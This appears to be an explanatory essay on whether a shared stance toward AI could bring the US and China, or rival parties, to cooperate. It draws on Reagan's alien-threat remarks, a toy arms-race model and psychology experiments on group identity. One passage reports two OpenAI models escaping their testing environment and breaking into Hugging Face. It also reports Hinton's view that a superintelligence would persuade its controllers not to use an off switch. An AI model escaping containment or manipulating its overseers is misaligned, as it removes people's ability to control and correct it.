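# Can a shared stance toward AI bring rival countries and parties to cooperate?

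## The claim that AI could unite rivals

Some scientists and commentators expect artificial intelligence to push rival countries and political parties toward cooperation, either because it threatens all of them or because it is so unlike any of them. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, and the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman hold versions of this view. They mainly have the United States and China in mind, though the same reasoning would apply to Republicans and Democrats.

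Rivals need fairly little in common at the start. They need a shared stance, meaning an attitude toward AI that people hold on both sides of a divide, such as the view that AI must stay under human control. They can share it without liking each other, just as two neighbours who dislike each other may both want a speed bump on their street. Much of the argument concerns superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. A single such system would outdo the best doctor, lawyer and programmer at their own jobs.

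### Reagan and the threat from another world

The idea that an outside threat could unite rivals is older than AI. Its best-known advocate was Ronald Reagan, who returned to it several times between 1985 and 1987. The Reagan Library's *Geneva Meeting Memoranda of Conversation* (2026) includes two State Department interpreters' account of a dinner the Gorbachevs gave on 19 November 1985, the first day of Reagan's Geneva summit with Mikhail Gorbachev. Answering Gorbachev's toast, Reagan repeated what he had just told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. He said that if people learned aliens were coming to attack the Earth on Halley's Comet, which was then approaching the sun, the knowledge would unite all the peoples of the world. He added a line from the Book of Acts about everyone being of one blood.

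Two weeks later, Reagan told the story to a school in Maryland. In *Remarks to the Students and Faculty at Fallston High School*, Reagan (1985) said he had made the remark in his private talks with Gorbachev, and he expanded on it. Faced with another species, the two countries would forget their "little local differences" and find out that "we really are all human beings here on this Earth together". But he didn't suppose anyone could wait for aliens to arrive, so the two sides would have to realize this by themselves.

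Gorbachev gave yet another account, which We Are The Mighty, a website about military life, reprints. He said Reagan suddenly asked whether the Soviet Union would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States. Gorbachev answered "No doubt about it," and Reagan promised the same. This is a smaller claim than the one in the school theater, because the two states pledge to help each other but remain separate and keep their differences.

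Ronald Reagan gave the most famous version of this argument to the United Nations General Assembly on 21 September 1987. In the Reagan Library (1987) transcript, he muses on "how quickly our differences worldwide would vanish" under an alien threat, then asks whether war is an alien force already present. John Greenewald, a television producer who searched Reagan's papers, found a handwritten note in which Reagan insisted on keeping what he called his "fantasy" in the speech, against his speechwriters' wishes.

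None of this was evidence that a shared threat unites rivals. On the day of the dinner, Gorbachev had pressed Reagan to give up the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, and Reagan had refused. In the 1987 speech, Reagan told the Soviets to leave Afghanistan. He also announced an agreement in principle to eliminate a whole class of nuclear missiles, but that followed a proposal he had made six years earlier, and no threat from space played a part in it.

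### AI in the aliens' place

People have applied this story to AI. In *Will international AI alignment cooperation trump the rights of weaker countries?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Brit quotes Reagan's line and asks whether an AI with its own aims is the alien threat he described. But Brit warns that if strong states must stay on good terms no matter what, weaker ones may suffer for it, and names Taiwan and Ukraine among the places where this could happen.

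Geoffrey Hinton expects rival states to cooperate on AI only where he thinks their interests coincide. Shapiro's article *Geoffrey Hinton* covers a seminar Hinton gave at the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences, but it was written with help from ChatGPT and is a weak source for anything beyond the quotations. Hinton expects no cooperation on autonomous weapons, because every major arms-supplying country is building them. He does expect states to work together to stop AI from taking over from people, because no country wants that outcome. As a precedent, he cited the Cold War, when the Americans and the Soviets worked together to prevent a nuclear catastrophe. He reasoned that China's leaders would want humans to keep control too, if only to keep their own power.

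Hinton does sometimes talk like Reagan. In November 2026 he told the American television program *Firing Line* that people are creating alien-like beings, in effect a new species. The Chinese news site 观察者网 translated the interview under the headline *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), which means "China understands AI far more deeply than the US government does". Chinese readers therefore saw a warning about a danger to everyone under a headline that favored China over the US government.

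Friedman has argued in several columns that AI could unite rivals, but the danger he cites varies. He wrote in *The one danger that should unite the US and China* (2025) that AI would drive the two countries closer together because "They will have no choice." He developed the thesis with Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft, who also describes AI as a new species. Some of the reasoning concerns machines escaping human control or criminals with powerful tools, but much of it concerns trade. Friedman, for example, would not accept a Chinese artificial hip that runs on Chinese AI unless both governments had agreed on rules for such devices. Mundie proposes putting a "trust adjudicator" in every AI system to check each action against a country's laws and, where no law applies, against widely held moral beliefs. He wants American and Chinese working groups to design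 it, on the model of nuclear arms control.

Just before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, Friedman recalled that Nixon and Mao had found a common enemy in the Soviet Union, and now proposed spreading disorder as the new one. His column, which ran in the Oman Observer as *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR* (2026), warned of "two guys in a cave with a laptop" and access to the latest models. In September, *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad* (Friedman, 2026), the Spanish version of another column, ranked control of AI above the US-China rivalry and urged Trump and Xi to act before a crisis forced them to.

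By then others agreed with him. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) put AI at the top of the agenda for that month's summit because of concern about catastrophic risks to humanity. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, analysts said the race could take humanity "off a cliff". In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Chris Hyams (2026) wanted both countries to make safety a priority. Hyams, a former head of the job site Indeed, sits on the board of a political fund that campaigns for limits on AI. His title still names a human opponent, but replaces China with the people who want to build AI as fast as possible, many of whom are Americans.

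### Enemy, contrast or shared problem

These writers slide between three claims that have different consequences.

One version of the claim is that AI can serve as a common enemy. Psychologists call the group a person sees as "us" the ingroup and a group they see as "them" an outgroup. For a home fan at a football match, the home supporters are the ingroup and the visiting supporters are an outgroup. In this version, AI becomes an outgroup so threatening that Americans and Chinese unite against it. The effect should then depend on fear of AI, and fade if AI comes to look safe.

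AI might also unite rivals by giving them a contrast. A Scot and an Englishwoman who would bicker at home may feel like compatriots after a week in Tokyo, though nobody there has threatened them. Similarly, a machine that talks and reasons but has no body or childhood might make any two humans seem similar. This effect should depend on how strange AI seems rather than how dangerous it is, so a friendly chatbot might produce it as well as a hostile one.

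Both of those work by changing who counts as "us". They are meant to create a common ingroup identity, a wider "us" that includes people from the former outgroup, as when fans of rival clubs cheer for the national team. Fans who also stay loyal to their own clubs have a dual identity, which is surely the more realistic hope for Americans and Chinese, or for Republicans and Democrats. The widest "us" is panhumanism, a sense of closeness with all human beings, whatever their race, religion or country. Someone who grieves over an earthquake on another continent as if it had struck her own town feels this closeness.

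The remaining claim is that AI is a shared problem that takes joint work. Two drivers who meet at a fallen tree too heavy for either to move have a superordinate goal, one that both want and neither can reach alone. Psychologists associate the idea with the Robbers Cave study of boys at a summer camp. The drivers may come to like each other as they work, but they can clear the road even if they don't. Hinton's argument about takeover and Mundie's referee both fall under this claim. Reagan used all three claims when he spoke of attackers on a comet, the discovery that "we really are all human beings", and war as a problem that nations had to solve together.

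### Four steps from danger to agreement

Reagan's sentence leaves out at least four steps between the threat and the end of all differences. Evidence for one step is only weak evidence for the next.

People on both sides have to see the same danger. Polls that put the same question to each side can test this, and so can leaders' statements. But similar answers can reflect different fears. An American who fears Chinese AI and a Chinese citizen who fears American AI will both tell a pollster that AI worries them. Even the dangers Hinton and Friedman describe, runaway machines and men in a cave, call for different remedies. This step may also lie partly in the future. Friedman (2026), in *El gran cambio que se viene en las relaciones USA-China*, named 2027 as the year in which both countries would fully grasp AI as an opportunity and a threat.

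Whether rivals feel that they belong together is a separate question. Researchers can test this by asking people how warm or close they feel toward the other side, ideally after randomly assigning them to read about either AI or something neutral. Between political parties, the relevant measure is affective polarization, which is dislike of people in the other party. For example, a father might mind his daughter marrying a supporter of the other side. Issue polarization is the distance between the parties' positions on a policy question. If both parties come to favour the same AI law, issue polarization has fallen, but their voters may dislike each other as much as before.

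People show most clearly that they are willing to cooperate when they make a sacrifice, such as giving up money in an experiment or supporting limits that would bind their own country as well as the rival. Survey answers require no sacrifice, and they can change quickly in response to elite cues, the signals from party leaders and allied media about which position belongs to their side. For example, a voter who has never thought about a trade treaty may turn against it the week her party's leader does.

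The last step is an agreement that holds. The test is years of compliance rather than friendly communiqués, especially compliance at times when a party could have gained by cheating. Most such agreements need verification, which means ways for one party to check that the other is keeping its word.

Rivals can act together on a common concern without first warming to each other, as the neighbours in the speed bump example do when they petition jointly. Hinton expects governments to do much the same.

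### AI as a prize

The main trouble with comparing AI to the aliens in Reagan's story is that AI has owners. A government sees advanced AI as a danger, but also as a source of wealth and military power that it might gain for itself. Friedman has an imaginary reader object that America needs to beat China to superintelligence, "not slow down to write rules with them". He also quotes Trump's declaration in July 2025 that America would win the AI race.

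Even people who favour talks accept that the US and China will compete on AI. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under Joe Biden, wants the US to outcompete China on the technology and work with it on the risks (*Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, 2026). Gewirtz and Sheehan judged that neither country was ready to slow down, though they had plenty to talk about (*How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, 2026).

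Ownership also weakens the contrast version of the claim. Americans may see a Chinese model more as an arm of the Chinese state than as a strange new kind of mind. Friedman himself predicts that every product containing AI will attract the suspicion that TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, already does. In that case, AI would deepen the existing division between "us" and "them".

The usual reply is that a superintelligence that escapes control harms its owner too. Hinton goes further and doubts that anyone would own it in any useful sense. He has no faith in an off switch, because a machine more persuasive than any human would talk whoever controlled the switch out of using it. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute* in July 2026, Sebastian Mallaby described how two OpenAI models had escaped from their testing environment and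 broken into Hugging Face, another American AI company. Hugging Face then used a Chinese model to work out what had happened, so the incident wasn't simply a case of humans against machines. It is only a small precedent, since the models broke into one company and did not take over, and OpenAI stayed in the AI race.

The strength of the reply depends on how likely control is to fail, as a toy calculation with invented numbers shows. Two states can each race for superintelligence or hold back. If one wins, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If either races, there is a probability *p* that control fails and each loses 9. A state that races alone can then expect (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or 1 − 10*p*, which is better than the 0 it gets from mutual restraint whenever *p* is below 10 percent.

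| What the two states do | Expected result for the first state, *p* = 5% | Expected result for the first state, *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| First races, second holds back | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| First holds back, second races | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5 percent, the first state does better by racing whatever the second does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Two petrol stations on the same corner face one if each gains by cutting its prices whatever the other does, though both would earn more if neither did. At 20 percent, the first state prefers to hold back if the second does, and to race if the second races. This is an assurance game. Two friends who have to carry a piano upstairs face one, since each wants to turn up only if the other does.

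So both governments can accept that lost control would ruin them equally and still race, because one of them puts the chance at 5 percent. Even if both put it at 20 percent, each will hold back only if it believes the other will too. Reagan made a related point on the morning of that dinner in Geneva, when he told Gorbachev that countries arm because they mistrust each other, rather than the reverse. The toy numbers are too pessimistic in one respect, because they keep the danger the same whether one state races or two. If one racer is less dangerous than two, holding back looks better. The numbers also fit Hinton's division of the risks. A government that builds autonomous weapons expects to stay in control of them, so it puts *p* close to zero and considers almost nothing but the prize.

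## Psychological experiments on shared identity and shared goals

Those who hope AI will unite rivals, as a common enemy or as a contrast to everything human, assume that people can change whom they count as "us" and "them". Psychologists have tried to bring about this change in laboratories, schools, a football stadium and a summer camp. They studied students, children and voters rather than governments, and some of the groups had existed for less than an hour. But unlike historians, experimenters can deliberately change the relations between two groups and see whether the groups then treat each other better.

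### How the line might move

Much of this work tests the common ingroup identity model, a theory by the American psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio. The model starts from people's habit of sorting others into groups. Dovidio, Gaertner and colleagues explain in *Recategorization and Prosocial Behavior* that people do this quickly and on slight grounds, such as looks or a shared fate. They then feel warmer toward their own group and help its members more readily. Much of the resulting bias comes from favoring insiders rather than treating outsiders worse. For example, a manager who likes to hire graduates of her old college may have nothing against other colleges.

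Everyone belongs to several groups at once, though, and the situation affects which of them comes to mind. Drawing attention to a wider group may lead people to see former outsiders as insiders. *Superordinate and Subgroup Identification as Predictors of Intergroup Evaluation in Common Ingroup Contexts* (Stone and Crisp, 2007) lists prompts that have had this effect in experiments, including cooperation, similar clothes, a good mood and a shared threat. According to the model, the former outsiders then benefit from the same favoritism as other insiders, so people should come to like them more without liking the members of their original group less. The model also predicts that the improvement will be greatest among those who feel most strongly that everyone is now in one group.

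Realistic group conflict theory, whose best-known advocate was the Turkish-American psychologist Muzafer Sherif, emphasizes goals instead. It holds that groups grow hostile when they compete for something only one of them can have, even if no member bore a grudge beforehand. For example, two villages may get on well until the river they share runs low. Telling the villagers that they all drink from the same river won't help much while one village's gain is the other's loss, but they may make peace if they have to build a dam together.

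Both theories imply that a joint task can reconcile rivals, but they have different implications for AI. If Gaertner and Dovidio are right, a sense of shared humanity in contrast to machines could soften the rivalry between Americans and Chinese even while their companies compete. If Sherif is right, the race for AI will create hostility even if people feel that shared identity, and only a danger that neither country can handle alone will reduce it.

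### Boys at a summer camp

Sherif tested his theory at three summer camps between 1949 and 1954. The last and most famous was at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) describes how the researchers chose boys aged 11 or 12 who had never met and came from similar, settled families, so that old quarrels or differences of background could not explain the results. They split the boys into two groups, who named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, and gave each group time to settle down on its own. Then they set the groups against each other in a tournament with prizes only for the winners. Soon the boys were trading insults and raiding each other's cabins, and the Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag.

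The staff brought the groups together seven times, for meals, films, fireworks and other activities, to test whether contact alone would make peace. The groups stayed hostile. The boys sat apart, one Rattler dropped his pencil when he noticed its brand was "Eagle", and one lunch ended in a food fight.

The researchers then introduced superordinate goals. They secretly shut off the camp's water, stuffed the tap on the storage tank with sacking and asked for about 25 volunteers to find the fault. Thirsty boys from both groups crowded around the tap, lent each other knives and took turns digging out the sacking. They cooperated all afternoon, but at supper they threw food at each other again. Later, each group paid $3.50 so they could rent *Treasure Island* together. On a camping trip, they used the rope from their tug-of-war to pull a truck that would not start.

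After several such tasks, the boys chose more friends from the other group. Eagles made up 6.4 percent of the Rattlers' friendship choices at the height of the conflict and 36.4 percent at the end. The Rattlers' share of the Eagles' choices rose from 7.5 to 23.2 percent. When the researchers asked the boys whom they disliked most, the share of Rattlers' answers naming Eagles fell from 75 to 15 percent, and the share of Eagles' answers naming Rattlers fell from 95 to about 47 percent. Most of the boys wanted to go home on the same bus, and on the way the Rattlers spent a $5 prize on malted milks for everyone. But the two groups remained distinct, and most friendships were still within them. Sherif and colleagues concluded that it took a series of joint tasks to end the hostility, and that one or two could not have done it.

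Mason, the boy who had become the Eagles' leader during the tournament, wanted his group to keep to itself, but the others followed him less and less as the joint tasks went on. Sherif concluded in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* that a leader who makes peace with opponents while his own side still wants to fight will lose his followers, whereas a shared goal gives him room to negotiate. This suggests that two presidents may struggle to settle AI between them while their publics see only a race.

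Sherif used a common enemy to bring groups together at his 1949 camp, but he refused to do so again because uniting some groups against others meant "larger and more devastating conflicts in the long run". This objection is weaker if the enemy is a machine, since no human group has to be left out, unless people think of the machine as belonging to someone. Even the water shortage at the 1954 camp, the usual example of a purely shared problem, came with a hint of human culprits. Before the water ran out, Sherif's staff told the boys that vandals had tampered with the system in the past, so that nobody would blame the camp.

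The staff intervened heavily in the experiments, as Gina Perry, a psychologist who interviewed former campers and staff, describes in *The view from the boys* (Perry, 2014). The researchers picked athletic boys because they expected them to be more competitive. They let the Eagles win the tournament because they feared the boys would go home if they lost, and they supplied matches for burning flags. At the 1953 camp, when the winners of a game congratulated the losers on their sportsmanship, a counsellor called them "soft". Some of the staff there pulled down a tent, hoping that one group would blame the other. Sherif later dismissed that study as a failure. Perry recalls the psychologist Michael Billig's remark that the adults were a third group in the experiments.

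This seriously weakens the claim that competition is enough to turn ordinary boys into enemies. The experimenters pushed the boys toward conflict, and in 1953 even that did not produce the result Sherif wanted. *Them and Us* (Dublin Review of Books, 2018) rightly notes that a manipulated experiment doesn't prove the theory wrong, but it doesn't support the theory much either.

The reconciliation is harder to dismiss. Perry writes that the boys were relieved to have the conflict over, so some of the improvement may have come from adults no longer stirring up trouble. No comparison group spent the same days at the camp without joint tasks. But the hostility lasted through all seven meetings after the tournament and began to fade only once the tasks had started. The tasks also depended on the camp staff, and the United States and China have no comparable authority above them. The staff created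 the water shortage, and when the boys got tired of digging at the tap, a staff member finished the job with a wrench.

### Merging two groups in a laboratory

In *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989) tried to change the boundary between groups. They ran sixty sessions at the University of Delaware, each with six students. Every session began with two groups of three in separate rooms. Each group chose a name and imagined that its plane had crashed in the Minnesota woods in January. It then ranked ten salvaged objects, such as a gun and a newspaper, by how much they would help the survivors.

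The trios then met for about ten minutes under one of three arrangements. In the merged arrangement, they sat in alternate seats around one table, chose a new name for all six and agreed on a single ranking. In the two-group arrangement, each trio sat together, kept its name and explained its own ranking. In the individual arrangement, the students sat at separate tables, gave themselves nicknames and spoke for themselves. Afterwards, all the students rated one another from 1 to 7 on likeability, honesty, cooperativeness and value to the discussion. They also said whom they would choose as leader if the crash were real.

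| Arrangement | Students who felt they were one group | Average rating of own trio | Average rating of other trio | Votes for a leader from own trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 72% | 5.71 | 5.54 | 44% |
| Two groups | 19% | 5.80 | 5.31 | 62% |
| Individuals | 16% | 5.39 | 5.12 | 65% |

Merging the two trios cut the gap between students' ratings of their own trio and the other from 0.49 points to 0.17, mainly because students rated the other trio higher, as the model predicts. Treating everyone as an individual also narrowed the gap, but mainly because students rated their own trio lower. On this evidence, "we are all one team" is a better message for encouraging rivals to cooperate than "we are all just individuals".

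The effect was still small in absolute terms, since the other trio's rating rose by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Within the merged sessions, students who felt more like one group showed less bias, but the correlation was only −0.18, where 0 means no connection and −1 a perfect one.

A bigger difficulty is that the sessions differed in more than whether the six students formed one group or two. Students could win a place in a $10 lottery. In the merged sessions, all six qualified only if they beat another group of six supposedly meeting elsewhere on campus, while in the two-group sessions the trios competed with each other. Before rating anybody, the merged groups also heard that they had won. So the merged students had a new name, a joint task, an outside rival and a victory to put them in a good mood, and any of these might have helped.

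Gaertner and colleagues could answer some of these objections. If winning explained the result, the students should also have liked the members of their original trio more, but they didn't. In an earlier experiment, Gaertner and Dovidio had both trios cooperate in every session and changed only the seating. Students in mixed seats felt more like one group and were less likely to vote for a leader from their own trio. In another team's experiment, groups that cooperated in coats of different colours showed more bias than groups in matching coats. The division between groups therefore seems to have an effect beyond that of the task. But the 1989 study can't separate the effect of the outside rival, which the "common enemy" version of the AI claim relies on, from the effects of its other features. Other researchers have since used robots as the outsiders.

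Experiments on helping are more informative about willingness to cooperate than ratings are. In one that Dovidio and colleagues describe, students heard a recording of a woman who was too ill to finish a project, and the experimenter asked them to put up posters for her. When the groups had stayed separate, students agreed to place an average of 4.83 posters if she was from their own group and 2.25 if she was from the other. When the groups had merged, the bias disappeared, with averages of 3.08 for someone from their original group and 3.92 for someone from the other. But the simple average of the two figures was about 3.5 in both cases, so the merger seems to have spread the same amount of help more evenly. This counts against the idea that former outsiders gain while insiders lose nothing.

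At a football game between the University of Delaware and a rival university, Black and white interviewers in team hats asked fans to answer questions about food. White fans agreed 59 percent of the time when a Black interviewer wore their own team's hat and 36 percent of the time when the interviewer wore the rival's. The hat made no clear difference for white interviewers.

The experiment most similar in structure to an arms race is one by Roderick Kramer and Marilynn Brewer, which Dovidio and colleagues also report. College students and non-students shared a pool of resources that each person could draw on and that the group could exhaust. When the pool ran low, participants encouraged to think of themselves as residents of the same city held back more than those encouraged to think of themselves as students and non-students. This is evidence that a wider identity can lead people to restrain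 themselves as well as speak kindly of each other. But overusing the pool was certain to hurt everyone who shared it, while governments disagree about how likely AI is to escape control.

### Americans first, Republicans and Democrats second

Political parties, unlike laboratory trios, have a history with each other. Matthew Levendusky, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested whether the same approach would reduce affective polarization. He explained his reasoning in Good Authority's *Will Trump's Fourth of July speech soften or sharpen Americans' partisan divisions*. A Democrat normally thinks of Republicans as a disliked outgroup, but Republicans are also fellow Americans, and a reminder of this might lead the Democrat to see them more that way.

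*Americans, not partisans* (Levendusky, 2017) randomly assigned some survey participants to a treatment that drew attention to their American identity. They then rated the other party about 5 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than participants who did not receive the treatment. The gains were smaller when participants only described why they were proud to be American or only answered questions about how American they felt. Republicans also became warmer toward Barack Obama while Democrats did not, which suggests that the treatment improved feelings toward opponents in particular. Treated participants attributed more good qualities to the other party, but not fewer bad ones.

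Levendusky looked for the same effect outside experiments. A large survey during the 2008 presidential campaign had interviewed people on randomly chosen days. Those interviewed near the Fourth of July, the American national holiday, rated the other party's candidate 1.7 to 3.6 points higher on a 100-point scale.

The holiday result has not held up well. Brandt and Turner-Zwinkels (2020), in *No Additional Evidence that Proximity to the July 4th Holiday Affects Affective Polarization*, questioned the same people every two weeks in 2019 and analysed the answers of 363 with a clear party or ideology. They asked how willing people were to be friends with someone from the other side, and found no change around the holiday. Their measure was different from Levendusky's and their sample much smaller, although following the same individuals partly makes up for the smaller sample. The political climate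 had also changed, and a speech by a divisive president may remind people of their party as much as of their country. These findings don't undermine Levendusky's randomized experiments, but they suggest that everyday reminders of a wider identity are less reliable than those in a researcher's questionnaire.

The largest test was the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a contest in which Jan Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 short treatments, proposed by academics and practitioners, on about 32,000 Americans. Stressing an identity that both parties share was among the most effective ways to reduce dislike of the other party, as was introducing likeable people with different political beliefs. But the treatments that most reduced support for undemocratic practices corrected false beliefs about the other side or warned that democracy might collapse.

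The best estimate of a typical effect comes from a meta-analysis by Holliday and colleagues, whose abstract appears in MindBlog's *Why depolarization is hard* (2025). It pooled results for 77 treatments of all kinds from 25 published studies, and the average treatment reduced hostility toward the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. In the *Election 2024 Report*, a survey analysis of American attitudes around that year's election, Republicans rated Democrats at 30.3 on a scale from 0 to 100. An improvement of 5.4 points would raise that rating to about 36, still well below the neutral midpoint of 50.

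Even that improvement faded within two weeks. Passing a law takes months and negotiating a treaty can take years, so the effect of one reminder of what people have in common would wear off long before anyone had to vote or sign. Levendusky thinks reminders are not enough. In an interview, *Can American identity reduce partisan animosity?* (Grossmann, 2024), his remedy also includes getting to know people on the other side and making friends with them.

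*When partisanship forms our identity* (Grossmann, 2022) reports on experiments in which the political scientist Emily West made people's party identity more or less prominent. She concluded that this identity does not explain why partisans dislike each other. If the dislike comes from something else, such as real disagreements, giving people a shared identity may leave the cause in place. West's result is a reason not to expect too much from a shared identity, but it is compatible with Levendusky's, because a wider identity could make people more generous toward opponents even if party identity isn't what made them hostile.

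### When a wider identity backfires

People often value the smaller group that a wider one would absorb. When a national chain buys a local bakery, the bakery's employees may resent the chain and become prouder of the old name. Stone and Crisp studied this reaction by having 85 British students read a passage arguing that being "British" no longer meant much and that Britons should see themselves simply as Europeans. Preference for British over French colleagues was strongest among the students who felt most British and weakest among those who felt most European.

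Everyone read the passage, so this result alone doesn't show that the passage made anyone more biased. Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg, whose work Stone and Crisp discuss, have more direct evidence. They found that students favoured their own faculty more when the experimenters stressed the university and played down the faculties. A later study by Crisp and colleagues traced the effect to students who identified strongly with their faculty.

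Stone and Crisp also found that feeling European was associated with less bias only after people were reminded of Europe. This suggests that appeals to humanity may work best on the people who need them least, those who already feel close to all human beings.

The usual answer is a dual identity, which has fair support. *On Melting Pots and Salad Bowls*, by Leslie, Bono and colleagues, combined 296 results on how people's beliefs about diversity relate to their treatment of other groups. People who thought group differences were worth acknowledging tended to be less prejudiced, with a correlation of −0.32. Results were mixed for beliefs that downplay differences. For instance, people who wanted minorities to adopt the majority's ways stereotyped other groups somewhat more. These results are mostly correlations, so they can't show that teaching people to value differences would make them less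 prejudiced.

A dual identity can also annoy the other side. In a study that Dovidio and colleagues describe, white students at Colgate University watched a video of a Black student who described himself in one of four ways. They showed the least prejudice toward Black people, and volunteered the most time to a Black student organization, when he called himself primarily a Colgate student. When he called himself a Black Colgate student, they showed about as much prejudice as when he called himself simply a Black person.

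*Little "We's"* (Guerra, Waldzus and colleagues, 2021) found a similar split among 224 schoolchildren aged 8 to 10, who met in ethnically mixed sessions. Seeing everyone as one national group improved white children's intentions toward Black children, because it changed how they thought the Black children saw them. The dual identity had the same effect on Black children's intentions toward white children. But in earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, Black children responded better to the single identity, so it isn't safe to predict which version will suit which side.

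Rivals can also agree that they belong to the same wider group but disagree about what its members should be like. The psychologists Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel called one form of this ingroup projection. People assume the wider group resembles their own smaller group, then judge everyone else as poor examples of it. A Parisian may think of the typical French person as a city dweller and see farmers as a little less French. Among Americans who defined being American narrowly, as being Christian, English-speaking and born in the United States, stronger American identity went with colder feelings toward the other party. Reminding these people that everyone is American might well make them colder toward the other party.

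The same could happen with "human". Americans and Chinese may both endorse human control of AI, but an American might imagine elected officials and courts in control, while a Chinese official imagines the Communist Party. Each could then sincerely see the other's arrangements as falling short of the shared principle. No experiment here tested that case, but it is the obvious one to test for projection.

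### From warmer feelings to action

Someone who comes to like the other side more may still vote and act as before. Dovidio and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which white Americans' racial prejudice correlated at only 0.32 with their behaviour toward Black people, which means prejudice could statistically account for about a tenth of the differences in behaviour. They add that contact between groups improves attitudes fairly dependably but has a less reliable effect on support for policies to help minorities.

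Leslie and colleagues found that people who believed in treating all groups by the same standards discriminated less (r = −0.48) but also tended to oppose policies such as affirmative action (r = −0.45). These positions are consistent, because a person can treat members of another group fairly and still think that a law in their favour is bad.

The *Election 2024 Report* notes that researchers still dispute how closely dislike of the other political party is tied to support for political violence or for breaking democratic norms. Someone might warm to the other party after reading about a common danger from AI and still reject its AI bill, because he thinks the bill would eliminate jobs or because his own party opposes it. To find out whether warmer feelings lead to cooperation, researchers would have to ask him about the bill too, and preferably ask again a few weeks later.

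## Experiments that make robots or AI the outside group

Gaertner and colleagues merged two groups of three students into one group of six and gave it another group to beat. People who hope AI will unite rivals expect machines to be that outside group. Psychologists have tested this idea, mostly with robots, and their results conflict. In some experiments, people who had been thinking about robots became more tolerant of other people, while in others they became less willing to help other people.

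The most hopeful results come from Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* They reported six studies with 3,312 participants, although the final samples they list add up to 3,022. They drew opposite predictions from two theories. Under realistic group conflict theory, robots should make people more hostile because workers will compete harder for the remaining jobs, but under the common ingroup identity model, robots could make people friendlier by drawing attention to what all humans share.

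### Six studies of robots and prejudice

The researchers first surveyed 181 people on how anxious they felt about robots, immigrants, and people of another race, religion or sexual orientation. People who worried more about robots tended to be less prejudiced on three measures, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.25. This is weak evidence, because some other trait could explain both attitudes. The researchers also subtracted each person's average score from their answers. This corrects for people who give high scores to everything, but it can create negative correlations by itself, because anyone who scores robots above their average must score something else below it.

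In the next experiment, 323 people each read one of two short news articles. "Robots: Here to Stay?" described robots taking more and more human jobs, while "Robots: Just a Fad?" called the rise of automation largely a myth. Readers of the first article said that, on average, 12 percent of the four outgroups made them anxious, compared with 17 percent for readers of the second. They also objected to fewer of the groups as neighbours, 0.38 on average compared with 0.59. They showed slightly less resentment of immigrants, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

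On all three measures, the gap between the two groups' averages was about 0.2 standard deviations (*d*). A standard deviation measures how much individuals vary. With that gap, a random reader of "Here to Stay?" would be more tolerant than a random reader of "Just a Fad?" about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Even the two clearer results only just passed the usual test for statistical significance. Nobody read a neutral article, so "Just a Fad?" may have made its readers less tolerant while the other article did nothing.

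The effect looked larger when people judged a robot directly. Jackson and colleagues asked 599 people how they would feel about members of the four outgroups as a child's spouse, a boss, a politician, a surgeon or a military commander. Half of them also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for the same roles. Those who rated the robot scored the human outgroups 7.7 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 100, than those who rated only humans.

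Participants may have rated an immigrant son-in-law higher because the alternative was a robot, without changing their minds about immigrants. That would be a simpler explanation than a new sense of shared humanity. The participants also never rated members of their own group. If the robot made every human look better, ratings of insiders would have risen too, and the gap between insiders and outsiders might have stayed the same.

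The researchers' next experiment addresses part of this objection because it included both Black and white workers. They asked 729 people to act as treasurer of an imaginary future community and divide $3,000 in bonuses among 30 workers. Participants saw the workers' photographs and job titles one at a time. When all the workers were human, participants gave Black workers $4.67 less on average than white workers. When about a quarter of the workers were robots, the gap was $1.29. If the robots had only made all humans look better, the gap would have stayed the same.

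But the money was imaginary, and the original gap was less than 5 percent of an average bonus of $100. The gap between Asian and white workers also shrank, from $2.58 to $1.18, but this could have been chance. Participants in the robot version also read that robots and humans lived and worked side by side with roughly equal status, which may have led them to divide the money more equally whether or not they felt closer to other humans.

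In the fairest test, Jackson and colleagues asked 583 people to write a few sentences about the growing robot workforce, a time they had been very anxious, or what they had eaten for breakfast. The breakfast topic provided a neutral comparison, and no robot appeared on any of the scales. To measure panhumanism, the researchers had people sort "you" and twelve human groups, such as Muslims, Catholics and left-wing extremists, into two boxes. Those who had written about robots put about one more group in the box with themselves, but they were no less prejudiced than the others on any of the three measures.

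The researchers still argued that robots had reduced prejudice indirectly, because robots increased panhumanism and people with more panhumanism were less prejudiced. But robots did not reduce prejudice overall, and generous sorters may already have been less prejudiced for reasons unrelated to robots. Jackson and colleagues suspect that the unusual sorting task distracted people from what they had written, or that the lack of an overall reduction was a fluke.

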